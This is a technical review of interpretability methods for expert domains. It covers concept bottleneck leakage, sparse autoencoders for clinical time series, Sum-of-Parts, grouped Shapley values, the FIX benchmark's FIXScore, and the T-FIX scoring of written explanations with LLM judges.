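Other tests use the same idea. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information about the answer that the concept probabilities add to the yes-or-no values. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) ranks the concepts by how closely they relate to the answer and trains a simple classifier on the least related ones. If the classifier predicts the answer better from the model's values for these concepts than from the true values, the model's values are leaking. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) proposes another measure, tested mainly on synthetic data.

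A model can have a low leakage score even though its concepts don't explain its predictions. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports CTL scores for four designs, each trained once. An ordinary bottleneck model scored 0.052, two more elaborate designs scored 0.098 and 0.108, and a fourth scored only 0.002. The fourth design predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts, so it doesn't need to store extra information in them.

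The simplest remedy is to round every concept to yes or no before the prediction stage receives it. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on synthetic tasks with deliberately uninformative concepts, and accuracy fell to near 50%, as expected when the concepts carry no useful information. Rounding also discards uncertainty, so "possibly a bone spur" becomes a plain yes or no. It can't make irrelevant concepts relevant either, and Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together capture a surprising amount about the data. High accuracy from a long list of rounded concepts is therefore weak evidence that their names matter.

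Increasing $\lambda$ also reduced leakage in Parisini and colleagues' experiments, but didn't eliminate it, and very high values disrupted training. The list of concepts mattered more. When they removed a large share of the concepts, leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons. It also rose in seven of nine when they used a linear prediction stage for a task that wasn't linear. This second result is a problem because developers often choose a linear stage so that experts can read its weights.

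Before involving any images, the developer should train several prediction stages on the experts' labels alone. If none of them predicts well, the list of concepts is missing something, and the developer should collect more concepts or accept that a concept bottleneck doesn't suit the task. This check takes very little work once the labels exist.

Some designs instead let extra information through on purpose. Concept embedding models represent each concept with a list of numbers, which gives the prediction stage far more information. They are often as accurate as standard networks, but Parisini and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing up to 90% of the concepts barely changed their accuracy on the bird task. If so few concepts are enough, the concept names can't explain much of the prediction. Other designs connect the image directly to the answer. *In Defense of Information Leakage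 in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts this as leakage too, but notes that removing such a connection can substantially reduce performance. A clinician shown either kind of model should know that its list of concepts explains only part of the prediction.

### Concepts from language models and autoencoders

To avoid labelling images by hand, developers can ask a language model to list relevant features. For melanoma, it might suggest "irregular border" and "several colours". A vision-language model, which has learned to match images with text, then scores how well each phrase fits each image, and a final layer learns to predict the diagnosis from those scores.

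A dermatologist could review the list in minutes, but checking the scores is harder. A high score for "irregular border" means only that the vision-language model places the image close to the phrase, and that model may have seen few skin lesions. Parisini and colleagues warn that bottleneck models using such scores can leak information, as other bottlenecks can, and recommend testing them on datasets where experts have already labelled the concepts. With SkinCon, for example, a developer could check whether the score for "ulcer" is high on the images that a dermatologist marked as showing one. This still requires expert labels, but only for a test set.

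Sparse autoencoders search for recurring patterns in the internal activity of a model that already makes predictions. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applies one to models that predict outcomes such as death in hospital from records of the first 48 hours of intensive care, which contain more than 130 variables. The autoencoder learns a dictionary of 1,280 patterns and has to reconstruct the model's internal activity for each patient from only a few of them, so it tends to learn patterns that recur across patients.

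Ordinary sparse autoencoders often find features tied to a single entry or a brief moment, but a clinical problem usually develops over hours and affects several measurements. Yeo and colleagues therefore give each pattern a small set of variables and up to four windows of time. A separately trained component then selects the windows that best reproduce the model's prediction. Finally, a language model names each pattern using raw values from the patients in whom it was strongest. An invented example is "falling blood pressure with rising heart rate, hours 10 to 18".

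Four clinicians rated the dictionary as plausible on average, but a pattern's name can be plausible and still wrong. The name is based on the strongest examples, and the same pattern may mean something else in patients where it is weaker. To catch such errors, an expert would need to see a range of cases for as many of the 1,280 patterns as anyone plans to use. Each dictionary also applies to only one model, so experts would have to repeat the checks when the hospital replaces the model.

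The training also favours patterns that stay within one clinical system, such as the heart or the kidneys. This probably gives the patterns simpler names, but it could make it harder to learn a concept like SIRS, whose criteria span several systems.

For tabular data, developers can sometimes replace a learned feature with a formula. In *A Step towards Interpretable Multimodal AI Models with MultiFIX*, Malafaia, Schlender and colleagues (2025) limit a network to three learned features per data type, then search for a short formula to replace each one. In one test, the relevant feature was whether the value in one column was larger than the value in another. An expert can check a formula that short, but all the experiments used synthetic data for which a simple formula existed.

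### Groups without expert labels

Software can also form groups from the input alone. A superpixel algorithm divides an image into small regions by joining neighbouring pixels of similar colour. A general segmentation model divides it using what the model learned from outlines of objects, mostly in everyday photographs. Clustering can then group regions that look alike across many images, so that an expert names each cluster instead of every region. Software might similarly cut a heart trace at fixed intervals or a document at the end of each sentence.

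These methods are attractive mainly because none of them requires an expert beforehand. Jin and colleagues consider annotations of expert features too expensive to collect at the scale needed for training. But colour and outline are only rough guides to what an expert would group together. A superpixel can straddle two organs that look similar under surgical lighting, and consolidation in a lung may have no clear edge. Common grouping methods did poorly when Jin and colleagues scored them against expert knowledge.

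These errors are at least easy to see, since a surgeon who looks at the outline can tell at once that it covers two organs. Extra information hidden in a concept value is harder to notice because the value looks exactly like one without it.

### Sum-of-Parts

A region that looks sensible may still be useless for the prediction. You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, let the task itself determine the groups. Their method converts an existing network into one whose prediction is a sum over groups, and it learns from the correct answers alone. For an image, it works as follows:

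1. The method divides the image into patches, and an attention module (a component that learns which parts of an input to weight) scores every patch several times over. Each round of scoring produces one group, made up of the top 20% of patches.
2. For each group, the method blanks out every other patch and runs the original network on what remains. This gives one output per group.
3. Another attention module assigns each group a weight between 0 and 1, setting many of the weights to exactly zero.
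4. The final prediction is the sum of the outputs multiplied by their weights.

Written as a formula, with $g_i$ for the mask that keeps group $i$, $h$ for the original network and $c_i$ for the weight, the prediction is

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i\, h(g_i \odot x)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that the mask multiplies each patch by one or zero. In an invented example, three groups in a photograph cover a dog's head, its back and the grass. The network's outputs for "beagle" are 5, 3 and 0.5, and the weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The head contributes 3, the back 1.2 and the grass nothing, for a total of 4.2. The model computes its answer by adding up these contributions, so they don't need to be estimated afterwards.

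The main drawback of Sum-of-Parts is lower accuracy. On a set of ordinary photographs, the original network was wrong 9.7% of the time and the Sum-of-Parts version 26.7%. The best of the other group-based models tested was wrong 30.6% of the time. On a text task the gap was smaller, with error rates of 31.8% for the original network and 36.6% for Sum-of-Parts. The explanation is exact for the Sum-of-Parts model but not for the original network. The method also takes up to 20 runs of the network per image, although five groups did about as well as 20.

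A mask could in principle leak the answer too. If the module drew one shape of mask for dogs and another for cats, the shape would reveal the class before the network processed any patches. You et al. tested for this by training a separate network to predict the class from the masks alone. Its accuracy was 0.10%, no better than chance, compared with 13.4% and 10.7% for masks made with two other methods.

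The groups overlapped fairly well with people's outlines of the objects in photographs, scoring 0.63 compared with 0.51 for the next best method. For text, the overlap with passages that people had marked as evidence was only 0.18. The groups also have no names, so an expert has to recognise them.

Cosmologists could name the groups in maps of matter in the universe with a simple threshold, because they already define a void as a region below the average density and a cluster as one far above it. Voids contributed 50.7% on average to the model's estimate of how much matter the universe contains, and clusters 34.0%. Few medical features have such a rule, so someone usually has to look at the groups one by one.

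### Scoring a group

Developers who keep their original model may prefer to group its features and compute Shapley values for the groups. The scores depend on whether the features are grouped before or after the values are computed. Suppose a model outputs 1 if features 1, 2 and 3 are all present and 0 otherwise. Whichever feature is added last raises the output from 0 to 1, and each is last in a third of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. Adding the scores of features 1 and 2 gives their group 2/3. But if the group is treated as a single feature from the start, there are only two features, and each is last in half the orders. The group then scores 1/2, and feature 3's score rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

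More generally, if a prediction needs $t$ features together and a group contains $j$ of them, then

$$\text{sum of separate scores} = \frac{j}{t}, \qquad \text{score as one player} = \frac{1}{t - j + 1}$$

Adding the features' scores gives the same result as scoring the group as one player when the group contains all $t$ features, or only one. Otherwise the sum is larger, and with pixels the difference can be large. If a prediction requires 100 pixels and an organ covers 99 of them, the organ scores 0.99 by addition and 0.5 as one player.

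The way software segments an image can change an organ's apparent importance. Suppose a prediction requires the gallbladder, the liver and a surgical instrument to all be visible. As three groups, they score 1/3 each. If the software splits the gallbladder into two groups and the prediction requires both, each of the four groups scores 1/4, so the gallbladder's total rises to 1/2 even though the model and the image are unchanged.

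Separate scores are also poor predictors of how features act together. In the three-feature example, scores of 1/3 suggest that adding features 1 and 2 to an empty input should raise the output by 2/3, but it stays at 0. You et al. prove that for some functions no set of single-feature scores can avoid such errors. A simple case is a model that responds to fever together with a fast pulse, and also to fever together with an abnormal white cell count. Two overlapping groups, each containing fever and one of the other signs, describe this model perfectly.

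They also show that the total error grows exponentially with the number of features, but so does the number of subsets included in that total, so the growth is less serious than it sounds. Their guarantee of zero error is hard to use in practice because it holds only if the groups match how the model combines features, which a developer rarely knows in advance.

The safest approach is to fix the groups before calculating any scores and keep them the same when comparing patients or models. A developer should also repeat the calculation with a different segmentation to see whether the ranking holds. Experts often want to know whether the model would still make its prediction without the organ, but a Shapley value doesn't show this. In the three-feature example, removing features 1 and 2 lowers the output by 1, from 1 to 0, although the group's score was 2/3 or 1/2.

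The table lists the methods by the kind of data on which researchers have tried them, or on which they are easiest to use.

| Data type | Method | Labels needed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Expert annotation | Every concept on every image | Too few examples of rare concepts |
| Images | Concept bottleneck model | Concepts and correct answers for training | Concept values carry hidden information |
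| Images | Concepts proposed by a language model | Correct answers, plus expert labels for a test set | A score may not measure what its name says |
| Images | Superpixels, segmentation or clustering | None | Regions cut across the units experts use |
| Images and text | Sum-of-Parts | Correct answers only | Lower accuracy, and groups without names |
| Clinical time series | Sparse autoencoder | None for the dictionary, but experts must check the names | Plausible names for patterns that mean something else |
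| Tables | Short formulas for learned features | Correct answers only | Real data may have no short formula |

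## Scoring feature groups against expert knowledge

Running a segmentation model over a thousand surgical images produces far more groups than any surgeon will agree to look through. A developer needs a score for how closely the groups match the units surgeons use, so that she can compare methods and show the surgeon only the better ones. Jin and colleagues, a team of surgeons, astrophysicists and computer scientists, built the FIX (Features Interpretable to eXperts) benchmark for this purpose. It has six datasets and one formula, FIXScore, which rates a set of groups from 0 to 1.

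### From one group to a whole set

The calculation starts with a function called ExpertAlign, which rates a single group. In the explicit case, someone has already outlined the structures that experts care about, and the group's rating is its best overlap with any of the outlines:

$$\text{ExpertAlign}(\hat g, x) = \max_{g^\star \in G^\star(x)} \frac{|\hat g \cap g^\star|}{|\hat g \cup g^\star|}$$

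Here $\hat g$ is the proposed group, $x$ is the input and $G^\star(x)$ is the set of outlined structures. The fraction divides shared area by total area, which is the overlap measure from the heat-map tests.

In the implicit case, the developer and the experts agree on a formula that rates any group directly, without drawn outlines. For instance, it might rate a group by how many of its pixels are darker than average. The formula takes effort to write, but it then applies to any number of inputs without further work.

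The next step moves from groups to low-level features. If $n_i$ of the proposed groups contain feature $i$, its FeatureAlign is the average of their ratings, or zero when $n_i$ is 0. FIXScore is then the average over all $d$ features:

$$\text{FeatureAlign}(i) = \frac{1}{n_i} \sum_{\hat g \,\ni\, i} \text{ExpertAlign}(\hat g, x)$$

$$\text{FIXScore} = \frac{\text{FeatureAlign}(1) + \dots + \text{FeatureAlign}(d)}{d}$$

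In a made-up picture of ten pixels, an expert has outlined two structures, pixels 1–5 and pixels 6–10. A program proposes two groups, pixels 1–4 and pixels 4–8. The first group shares four pixels with the first structure, and together they cover five, so it scores 4/5, or 0.80. The second group overlaps both structures. It matches the second better, sharing three of the seven pixels they cover together, so it scores 3/7, or about 0.43.

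| Pixels | Groups that contain them | FeatureAlign |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | First | 0.80 |
| 4 | Both | 0.61 |
| 5–8 | Second | 0.43 |
| 9–10 | Neither | 0 |

The average over the ten pixels is 0.473.

FIXScore averages over pixels, so the score depends on how much of the picture the groups cover. Pixels 9 and 10 count as zero until some group includes them. Adding them as a third group, which would score 0.40, raises the total to 0.553. If FIXScore averaged the ratings of the groups instead, a program could score 1 by submitting one perfect outline of a small organ and ignoring the rest of the picture.

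Jin and colleagues also wanted to stop programs from raising their score by submitting the same good group repeatedly. They claim to have prevented this only for a perfect set of groups, whose score of 1 can't go any higher. On DebugML, the research group's blog, they slightly overstate this by saying the design prevents near-duplicate groups from inflating the score. If the program submits its first group twice, pixel 4 belongs to two groups rated 0.80 and one rated 0.43, and FIXScore rises from 0.473 to 0.479. The increase is small because copies matter only for pixels that several groups share. Even unlimited copies would raise the score only to 0.491.

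A single group containing all ten pixels is a bigger problem. It shares five of its ten pixels with each structure, so every pixel and the whole set score 0.50. That is higher than the program's 0.473, although an expert learns nothing from a group containing the entire picture. In the explicit case, the score of such a group is always the largest structure's share of the picture. Cutting the picture too finely lowers the score. The groups {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5}, {6, 7}, {8, 9} and {10} never cross a boundary, yet they score only 0.36 because each is a small part of its structure.

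### The six datasets

Jin and colleagues chose the tasks by three criteria. Experts had to help write the scoring rules, using ideas widely accepted in their field. The experts also had to reason in larger units than the pixels, words or readings that the model receives. The tasks had to be varied enough that a method tailored to one would gain little on the rest.

| Dataset | Inputs | The model predicts | What counts as an expert feature |
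|---|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder surgery | 1,015 video frames | Where it is safe to cut | Liver, gallbladder and hepatocystic triangle (explicit) |
| Chest X-ray | 28,868 images | 14 findings | 14 anatomical structures (explicit) |
| Mass maps | 110,000 simulated maps of matter | Two properties of the early universe | Voids and clusters (implicit) |
| Supernova | About 7,800 simulated telescope records | Type of object | Periods when brightness at one wavelength follows a straight line (implicit) |
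| Politeness | 22,800 snippets from Wikipedia editors' discussions | Politeness, from −2 to 2 | Word categories from research on politeness (implicit) |
| Emotion | 58,000 Reddit comments | 27 emotions, or neutral | Words close together on a psychological map of emotions (implicit) |

Jin and colleagues intend the score for testing methods, not for training them, because outlines are costly and the implicit formulas are "by no means comprehensive".

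Surgeons in the United States remove more than 750,000 gallbladders a year. A common complication is bile duct injury, which is associated with an eightfold increase in mortality. One analysis that Jin and colleagues cite traced 97% of these injuries to surgeons misperceiving what they saw. Surgeons therefore establish a "critical view of safety" before doing anything irreversible, by identifying the organs and structures that determine where they can cut. For this dataset, surgeons marked the liver, the gallbladder and the hepatocystic triangle, a small area beside the gallbladder that contains the vessels they have to find.

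In the preprint, Jin and colleagues split the frames between training and test sets at random, so nearly identical frames from one operation could end up in both. In the published version, they split the frames by video. According to the dataset description from BrachioLab, the group behind the benchmark, the 230 test frames come from 26 videos and the 785 training frames from 92 others. Anyone building a similar test should also split by video, or by patient.

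The chest X-ray structures include the lungs, heart, aorta, spine and collarbones. Jin and colleagues could not find a dataset with both findings and anatomical outlines, so they had a pretrained segmentation model draw the outlines. The outlines therefore come less directly from experts than the label "explicit expert features" suggests. A method that traced the edge of the heart better than the segmentation model did would score lower for it, and a high score shows agreement with another model more directly than agreement with radiologists.

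The FIXScore formula uses the groups and the image, but not the model's answer or how important each group was to it. In the X-ray task, a perfect outline of the left collarbone therefore scores 1 even if the model has predicted fluid around the right lung. The score measures whether the groups are recognisable, so a developer still has to check whether the explanation picks out the ones relevant to the prediction.

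For politeness, the experts' knowledge is a lexicon, a set of word lists with headings such as gratitude, apology and first-person pronouns. Separate lexicons exist for English, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, because politeness takes different forms in different languages. A language model converts each word into a list of numbers (an embedding), and words used in similar ways get similar lists. Averaging the embeddings of all the words under one heading gives that category a centre, $c$. The score of a group is its average similarity to the closest centre:

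$$\text{ExpertAlign}(\hat g, x) = \max_{c \in C} \frac{1}{|\hat g|} \sum_{w \in \hat g} \cos(w, c)$$

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. A group consisting of "my" and "I" should score well because both words are close to the centre for first-person pronouns.

### Results on images

Jin and colleagues scored groups from standard methods, most of which need no expert labels. Quickshift and Watershed are superpixel algorithms, and the Segment Anything Model (SAM) is a general segmentation model. CRAFT derives concept maps from a trained network. Clustering merges Quickshift regions that look alike, and Archipelago merges regions whose effects on a network depend on one another.

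| Groups | Surgery | Chest X-ray | Mass maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture as one group | 0.465 | 0.215 | 0.548 |
| Random pixels | 0.108 | 0.043 | 0.551 |
| Square patches | 0.033 | 0.100 | 0.556 |
| Quickshift | 0.266 | 0.342 | 0.549 |
| Watershed | 0.281 | 0.145 | 0.559 |
| SAM | 0.364 | 0.315 | 0.552 |
| CRAFT | 0.028 | 0.118 | 0.400 |
| Clustering | 0.284 | 0.263 | 0.552 |
| Archipelago | 0.327 | 0.215 | 0.554 |

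On surgical images, treating the whole picture as a single group scores higher than every real method. Chance can't explain its lead over SAM, since the uncertainty on both scores is below 0.01. As with the ten pixels, the explanation is the size of the largest labelled region. It fills about 46% of a frame on average, so a group that includes everything scores about 0.46. A surgeon would much prefer SAM's regions, some of which presumably follow the edge of an organ, but SAM also produces fragments and groups that match nothing.

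The surgical scores may also have a maximum well below 1. Jin and colleagues prove that perfect outlines score 1, but only if the structures cover every pixel. Each pixel in this dataset is liver, gallbladder, triangle or background. Suppose that only the first three count as structures and that, with invented numbers, the liver fills 45% of a frame, the gallbladder 12% and the triangle 3%. Perfect outlines would then score 0.60, because the background pixels belong to no group and count as zero. Adding the useless whole-picture group would raise the score to 0.615. If background also counts as a structure, the maximum is 1 again, but a method can then get much of its score by outlining the background, which surgeons care about least.

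Averaging over pixels also gives large organs most of the weight. In the same invented frame, a method that missed the triangle completely would score only about 0.03 lower, even though the triangle is the area the surgeon most needs to find.

The X-ray scores are easier to interpret. No single structure fills much of the image, so treating the whole image as one group scores only 0.215. Quickshift, SAM and clustering score clearly higher, but the other four methods do not. Jin and colleagues write that Quickshift outperformed Watershed on both medical datasets, although in their table Watershed scores slightly higher on the surgery dataset.

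On mass maps, random pixels are level with nearly every method, and this probably has more to do with the scoring rule than with the methods. The rule applies the cosmologists' density thresholds to each pixel, with three standard deviations above the average as the cutoff for a cluster. A group's score is the share of its pixels that are either void or cluster, multiplied by a purity term:

$$\text{Purity} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(2 + p_v \log_2 p_v + p_c \log_2 p_c\right)$$

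where $p_v$ and $p_c$ are the proportions of void and cluster among those pixels. Purity is 1 when they are all of one kind. Jin and colleagues describe an even mixture as scoring 0, but the formula gives 0.5, and the scores printed beside their example groups agree with the formula.

Voids are large and clusters are small bright dots, so almost any group of pixels contains plenty of void and very little cluster. In an invented map with 58% void, 1% cluster and 41% neither, the whole map as one group scores 0.553. If groups don't overlap, the best possible score is 0.59, the total share of void and cluster, which a cosmologist's perfect outlines would reach. The useless single group therefore scores only 0.04 less than a perfect set. If the real maps are similar, the narrow range of scores for all methods except CRAFT (0.548 to 0.559) gives a cosmologist very little basis for choosing among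 them.

### Results on text and telescope data

| Groups | Politeness | Emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Whole text as one group | 0.607 | 0.010 |
| Random words | 0.648 | 0.030 |
| Each word alone | 0.685 | 0.118 |
| Phrases | 0.635 | 0.020 |
| Sentences | 0.611 | 0.012 |
| Clustering | 0.668 | 0.091 |
| Archipelago | 0.677 | 0.053 |

On politeness, single words scored highest, and random groups of words scored higher than phrases and sentences. Jin and colleagues conclude that individual words are the features most aligned with expert knowledge, but the politeness formula would have favoured single words over phrases and sentences whatever the texts contained.

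Suppose "sorry" has a similarity of 0.9 to the apology category and 0.5 to gratitude, and "thanks" has the reverse. As separate groups, each word uses its own best category and scores 0.9. As one group, they have to share a category, and either choice gives an average of 0.7. The same holds for any group $g$:

$$\max_{c} \sum_{w \in g} \cos(w, c) \;\le\; \sum_{w \in g} \max_{c} \cos(w, c)$$

Combining words into larger groups that don't overlap can therefore never raise the score. So we know in advance that words will score at least as high as phrases, phrases at least as high as sentences, and sentences at least as high as whole texts. Random groups probably scored higher than phrases because the method could form up to 40 groups from a short snippet, which made the groups smaller.

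This is awkward for a benchmark whose definition of an expert feature begins with grouping related items. It also means that a group can score fairly high without being recognisable. Jin and colleagues list the group "spellchecker", "vandalized", "little" and "slower" as highly aligned, but a linguist would probably struggle to name what these words have in common.

The emotion scores are even less reliable. The scoring rule places words on a plane with two axes, valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is). Emotions should lie near a circle on this plane, so groups score higher when their words are close to the circle and to one another. In the preprint's table, Jin and colleagues gave the whole comment the highest score, 0.960, and single words the lowest, 0.577. In the published table, the order is reversed. The only change to the printed formula is an added tanh,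 which compresses large values but preserves their order, so it can't explain the reversal.

The formula doesn't match the published numbers either. A single word has no distance from the rest of its group, so the formula gives every word alone a score of 0.76, whether it is "furious" or "table". The published table gives 0.118. The scoring program must therefore differ from the formula, and a developer should read the code before relying on this column.

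Supernovae provide the benchmark's clearest case of a method finding something that trivial groups miss. The rule is stricter here. A good group is a period with few gaps in the data when the brightness at one wavelength rises or falls steadily. The whole record scores 0.015, random groups score 0.036, and equal slices score at most 0.056, while clustering scores 0.262 and Archipelago 0.257. In the preprint, these two methods scored only 0.130 and 0.095, a much smaller lead over the best slices, which scored the same 0.056.

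### What the score leaves open

Jin and colleagues conclude that popular methods align poorly with expert knowledge. This is a fair reading of the results on surgical images, where no method beat a group that a developer could produce without looking at the picture. But a low score doesn't always mean a method is bad, because parts of an image may belong to no structure and the highest possible score may be well below 1. Scores also aren't comparable between tasks, as Jin and colleagues warn. The 0.685 for politeness and the 0.342 for chest X-rays come from different rules, and the first is only 0.04 above random.

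The benchmark uses one set of outlines or one formula per task. Jin and colleagues chose criteria that each field generally accepts and left conflicting expert opinions to later work. This may be reasonable for organs, since surgeons seldom disagree about which organ is the liver. A single reference would be much harder to justify for findings such as consolidation, where radiologists can disagree about how far the affected area extends. A method could then lose points for matching one competent radiologist's outline instead of another's.

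No users took part in the tests. Jin and colleagues name "application-grounded" evaluation, meaning tests with human users on realistic tasks, as a main objective. The benchmark has realistic tasks and rules that experts helped to write, but nobody asked a surgeon, for example, whether she preferred the higher-scoring of two sets of groups. The practical meaning of a 0.05 difference in score is therefore unknown.

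Later work could have provided some of this evidence, but no paper on a group-finding method from 2025 or 2026 appears to report a FIXScore. Havaldar and colleagues restate the formula to extend the idea to written explanations. The closest test is by You and colleagues, who applied Sum-of-Parts to maps from the same cosmological simulations. On their own purity measure, their groups scored 0.647 and the next best method scored 0.529. Those figures can't be compared with FIXScores, so it remains unknown whether groups learned from the task would do better on the benchmark than groups based on appearance.

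### Scoring your own groups

The formula is still useful for comparing methods on a single task if the developer works out what a useless method and a perfect one would score. BrachioLab's *FIX* website offers the datasets and notebooks, and the group's code is in a free Python package, *exlib*. Jin and colleagues also give short instructions for adding a new task, which the following steps expand.

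1. Decide whether experts can outline the relevant structures. If they can, ask two of them to mark the same set of inputs independently, including only structures they would mention when discussing this particular prediction.
2. If they can't, write a formula with them. Before using it, ask them to rank about twenty groups by eye and check that the formula puts the groups in roughly the same order.
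3. Score the trivial groups before any real method. These are the whole input as one group, each feature alone, a regular grid, and random groups similar in number and size to the ones under test. The whole input is the hardest to beat when one structure fills much of the picture, and random or single-feature groups are the hardest when the formula averages over a group's members.
4. Find the ceiling by scoring the first expert's outlines against themselves. Then score the second expert's outlines against the first's, which gives a more realistic target.
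5. Remove duplicates from the candidate groups, score what is left, and place the result between the best trivial score and the second expert's score. If the whole picture scores 0.45, the second surgeon 0.57 and the new method 0.51, the method has closed half the gap.
6. Report the best overlap for each structure separately. An average over pixels can hide the complete loss of a small structure such as the hepatocystic triangle.
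7. Show an expert some of the highest- and lowest-scoring groups without their scores and ask her to name each one. If she can't name a group that scored well, revise the scoring rule before using it to choose a method.

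## Scoring a written explanation against expert criteria

A written explanation is harder to score than a set of feature groups because it can repeat one piece of evidence in different words, mention things that aren't in the input, or spread one argument over three sentences. To handle these problems, Havaldar and colleagues designed T-FIX, which adapts FIXScore's approach to prose. Three of its seven tasks are medical: finding safe places to cut in gallbladder surgery, predicting cardiac arrest, and predicting sepsis.

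T-FIX compares each explanation with a list of criteria. Each criterion is a written statement of domain knowledge, for example that people aged 65 or over are more susceptible to sepsis. The same list is used for every explanation of a task, including ones that no expert has read, so the experts only have to do their work once.

### Writing the criteria

A language model wrote the first draft of each list. Havaldar and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 deep research tool review the published literature and propose criteria with citations. Ten experts (five surgeons and physicians, three cosmologists and two psychologists) then removed wrong criteria, added missing ones and revised the rest over at least two rounds. The finished lists have between 6 and 19 criteria each, and 78 altogether. Sepsis has nine:

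| Criterion | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Older age | 65 or over |
| SIRS | At least two of the four signs |
| qSOFA, a quick bedside score | At least two of: breathing rate of 22 or more, systolic blood pressure of 100 or less, altered mental state |
| NEWS, an early warning score | 5 points or more, based on vital signs |
| Lactate in the blood | 2 mmol/L or more in the first two hours |
| Shock index | Heart rate divided by systolic pressure is 1.0 or more, or has risen by 0.3 |
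| Low blood pressure | Systolic below 90, mean below 70, or a drop of 40 |
| SOFA, a score for organ failure | A rise of 2 points or more |
| Early treatment | Broad-spectrum antibiotics or blood cultures within two hours |

The experts left about 90% of the drafted criteria unchanged. The drafts may have been good, since guidelines already give sepsis thresholds. But reviewing a draft is a lenient check, as it was for the skin-lesion labels, and an expert may not notice what is missing from a list. A developer could check for missing criteria by asking one expert to write her own list before seeing the draft.

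Havaldar and colleagues make the expert's review optional in their instructions for adding a new task. Skipping it would be a mistake in medicine, because the score would then measure agreement with one language model's summary of the literature.

Some expert judgement may also be hard to write down. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) compared ways of making a language model judge proposals as each of nine experts would. Giving the model explicit criteria did not consistently bring its judgements closer to the expert's. Judging proposals is more subjective than reading a lactate result, so the problem is probably smaller for sepsis. But the sepsis experts in the T-FIX study said that diagnosis in practice is more flexible than rigid scoring systems. T-FIX allows for some disagreement, since a hospital can replace any criterion its own physicians reject.

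### From a paragraph to a score

An LLM judge, a large language model that scores text in place of a human rater, applies the criteria in four stages. The main experiments used GPT-5-mini as the judge.

1. **Extract the claims.** The judge splits the explanation into claims, each a self-contained statement of one fact, and is supposed to merge restatements of the same fact.
2. **Drop ungrounded claims.** A claim passes only if the input supports it and it helps to explain the prediction. On average 76.8% of claims pass. The others score zero but still count towards the total number of claims.
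3. **Group and rate.** For each criterion, the judge collects all the related claims and rates them together as a complete match (1), a partial match (0.5) or no match (0).
4. **Average.** Each claim takes the highest rating among the groups it belongs to, and the explanation's score is the average over all its claims.

With $n$ for the number of claims, $K_i$ for the criteria whose groups contain claim $i$, and $s_k$ for the rating of criterion $k$'s group, the score is

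$$\text{T-FIXScore} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{k \in K_i} s_k$$

where a claim that belongs to no group counts as zero.

In an invented case, a model predicts a high risk of sepsis and gives five reasons.

| Claim | In the record? | Closest criterion | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature of 38.9°C | Yes | SIRS, complete | 1 |
| Heart rate of 118 | Yes | SIRS, complete | 1 |
| Breathing rate of 24 | Yes | SIRS, complete | 1 |
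| Visible distress | No | None | 0 |
| Age of 37 | Yes | None, since the age criterion starts at 65 | 0 |

The explanation scores 3/5, or 0.6. Without the grouping stage, the judge would rate each vital sign as a partial match, because a fast pulse alone does not make a positive SIRS screen, and the total would fall to 1.5/5, or 0.3. Havaldar and colleagues' first version rated claims one at a time, until the experts pointed out that some criteria need several facts together.

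The experts also influenced the rating scale. The judge originally scored from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, but nobody could explain the difference between 0.4 and 0.6, and the ratings changed from run to run.

### Why a claim keeps its best rating

One fact can be relevant to several criteria. Heart rate is part of both the SIRS screen and the shock index, which also requires blood pressure. The invented explanation gives no blood pressure, so a judge might reasonably rate the shock-index group as partial. Averaging each claim's ratings would then lower the heart-rate claim's score from 1 to 0.75, although nothing is wrong with the claim. Taking the maximum rating instead keeps the score at 1.

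Unlike T-FIX, FIXScore uses an average, because its groups are the explanation and a bad group should lower the score. In T-FIX, the judge forms the groups only for scoring, so a loose match may be the judge's mistake.

Havaldar and colleagues prove that taking the maximum is the only rule for combining a claim's ratings that meets their three requirements. A claim that matches one criterion should keep that rating, weaker matches should never lower it, and no combination of matches should score higher than the best one. Adding weaker ratings to the best one can therefore neither lower nor raise the score, so it must equal the maximum.

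The drawback is that one overgenerous rating gives a claim full credit. Suppose the judge wrongly rates an unrelated group as complete 5% of the time. A claim that belongs to four such groups would have a $1 - 0.95^4$, or 19%, chance of an undeserved 1, if the mistakes are independent. Havaldar and colleagues also told the judge to be more inclusive when forming groups, because it had been leaving out relevant claims. Both choices probably make the scores too high more often than too low.

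### Omissions and reassuring findings

If the model deletes "visible distress" and the patient's age, the invented explanation scores 3/3, or 1.0. Deleting "visible distress" improves the explanation because nobody observed it. But suppose the record also shows a lactate of 3.1 and a systolic pressure of 105, which gives a shock index of 118/105, or 1.12. The lactate and the shock index each meet a criterion, and a physician would certainly want to know about the lactate. The explanation still scores 1.0, even though it mentions neither.

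Mentioning them could even lower its score. If the model added a vague sentence about lactate that the judge rated as partial, the score would fall from 1.0 to 3.5/4, or 0.875. Training a model to raise its T-FIXScore might therefore produce one that writes as little as possible. FIXScore doesn't have this problem, because it falls when the groups leave out part of the input.

The simplest remedy is to also report the share of the criteria met by the patient's record that the explanation mentions. This patient meets at least three criteria (SIRS, lactate and shock index), and the explanation mentions one of them. Most of the sepsis criteria are numerical thresholds, so an ordinary program could work out which ones apply without an LLM judge.

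Havaldar and colleagues measured coverage only across whole datasets. They used entropy, which is higher when a task's explanations refer to more of its criteria and spread those references more evenly. Entropy was higher for politeness and emotion, where scores are high, than for surgery and cardiac arrest. They suggest that better explanations may need a wider range of criteria, but note that this is only a correlation. A simpler explanation is that the lists of criteria differ in length. Politeness has 19 criteria and emotion 18, while surgery has 9 and cardiac arrest 10. The highest possible entropy is 4.2 bits with 19 criteria and 3.2 with 9, so longer lists have an advantage unless someone corrects for length.

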